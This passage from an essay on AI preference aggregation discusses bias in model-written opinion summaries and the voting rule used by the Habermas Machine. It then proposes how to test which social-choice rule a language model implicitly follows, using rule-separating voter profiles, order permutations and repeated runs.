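A summary of many opinions also combines preferences, because the writer must decide how much space each view gets. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 written opinions about ten public questions. The models' summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and the order of the opinions affected the results. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that a speaker's place in the order of a debate can affect whether the summary includes them. Summarising in stages reduced this bias.

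The Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups to agree on, uses an explicit vote instead. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the system generates 16 statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and keeps the winner under the Schulze method, a Condorcet rule. It produces four statements this way. The members then rank those four themselves, and the Schulze method is used again to pick the final one.

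The paper objects that this rule lets a slight majority override a minority, which seems a serious fault in a search for common ground. But because the rule is explicit, critics can identify the fault and propose a replacement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that designers could change the rule to give minorities more influence. Someone who asks a chatbot for a fair summary has no explicit rule to inspect or change.

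### A test that could identify the rule

Matching a reference rule is informative only when other plausible rules would give a different answer. Suppose a model follows either Borda or Copeland but mistakenly picks the other rule's winner 5 percent of the time. Each time it picks the Borda winner when the two rules disagree, the odds that it follows Borda rise by a factor of 19. A thousand correct answers on profiles where the rules agree leave the odds unchanged. Moore and colleagues found that the sum and the product disagreed on only 0.7 percent of a sample of Moral Machine problems, so a model that always followed the product would match the sum on nearly all of them.

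A test should therefore concentrate on profiles that separate the rules. Three small ones, two of them already familiar, are enough to distinguish four rules:

| Profile | Plurality | Copeland | Borda | 2-approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two voters rank a, c, b; three rank b, a, c | b | b | a | a |
| The 21 voters who rank p, q, r and s | p | r | q | q |
| Four voters rank a, b, c; one ranks c, b, a | a | a | a | b |

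Each column has a different pattern of winners, so if a model followed one of these rules without error, its answers would show which one. A test needs a few hundred newly generated profiles, since models may have seen published examples such as the five-voter profile from Maura-Rivero and colleagues. It should also include easy profiles and trials that tell the model which rule to apply. If the model gets these wrong, its other answers may reflect bad arithmetic instead of a different rule.

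Each profile should appear several times, with the voters and alternatives in many different orders and with different labels. The Borda count and its main rivals are anonymous and neutral, so these changes should not affect which alternative wins. But order can affect a language model's choice, as Yang and colleagues found when they reversed a list of city projects. If three alternatives appear equally often in each position and the one listed first wins much more than a third of the time, its position is influencing the choice.

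Researchers should also repeat each prompt verbatim. If a model picks a given alternative with probability p on each run, two runs will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Claude's 20 percent rate of change would correspond to a p of about 0.89 if all profiles were equally uncertain. But the same rate could come from a few profiles where the choice is nearly 50–50 and many where it never changes. Fifty runs per profile would distinguish these cases, with a standard error of at most seven percentage points for each choice.

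The reference rules should include plurality, Copeland, Kemeny, Borda and 2-approval, plus the sum, product and minimum of the ratings if the model sees them. With so many rules, one may fit well by luck. Researchers can guard against this by finding the best-fitting rule on half the profiles and testing its predictions on the other half. They should also vary the request, since "the group's choice", "the fairest choice" and "the best compromise" may lead the model to use different rules. If the best rule changes with the wording or predicts poorly, they should conclude that the model has no fixed rule.

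Researchers should ask the model to explain its choice in only half the runs, because the request might change the choice. To check the explanations, someone who hasn't seen the model's choices can work out which rule each explanation describes and apply that rule to the profile. For the 21 voters, an explanation based on the most first choices should come with a choice of p, and one based on average rank should come with a choice of q. Researchers should report separately how many explanations describe a definite rule and how many of those rules produce the model's choice. They should count only profiles on which the rules pick different winners, because almost any explanation would fit the others.
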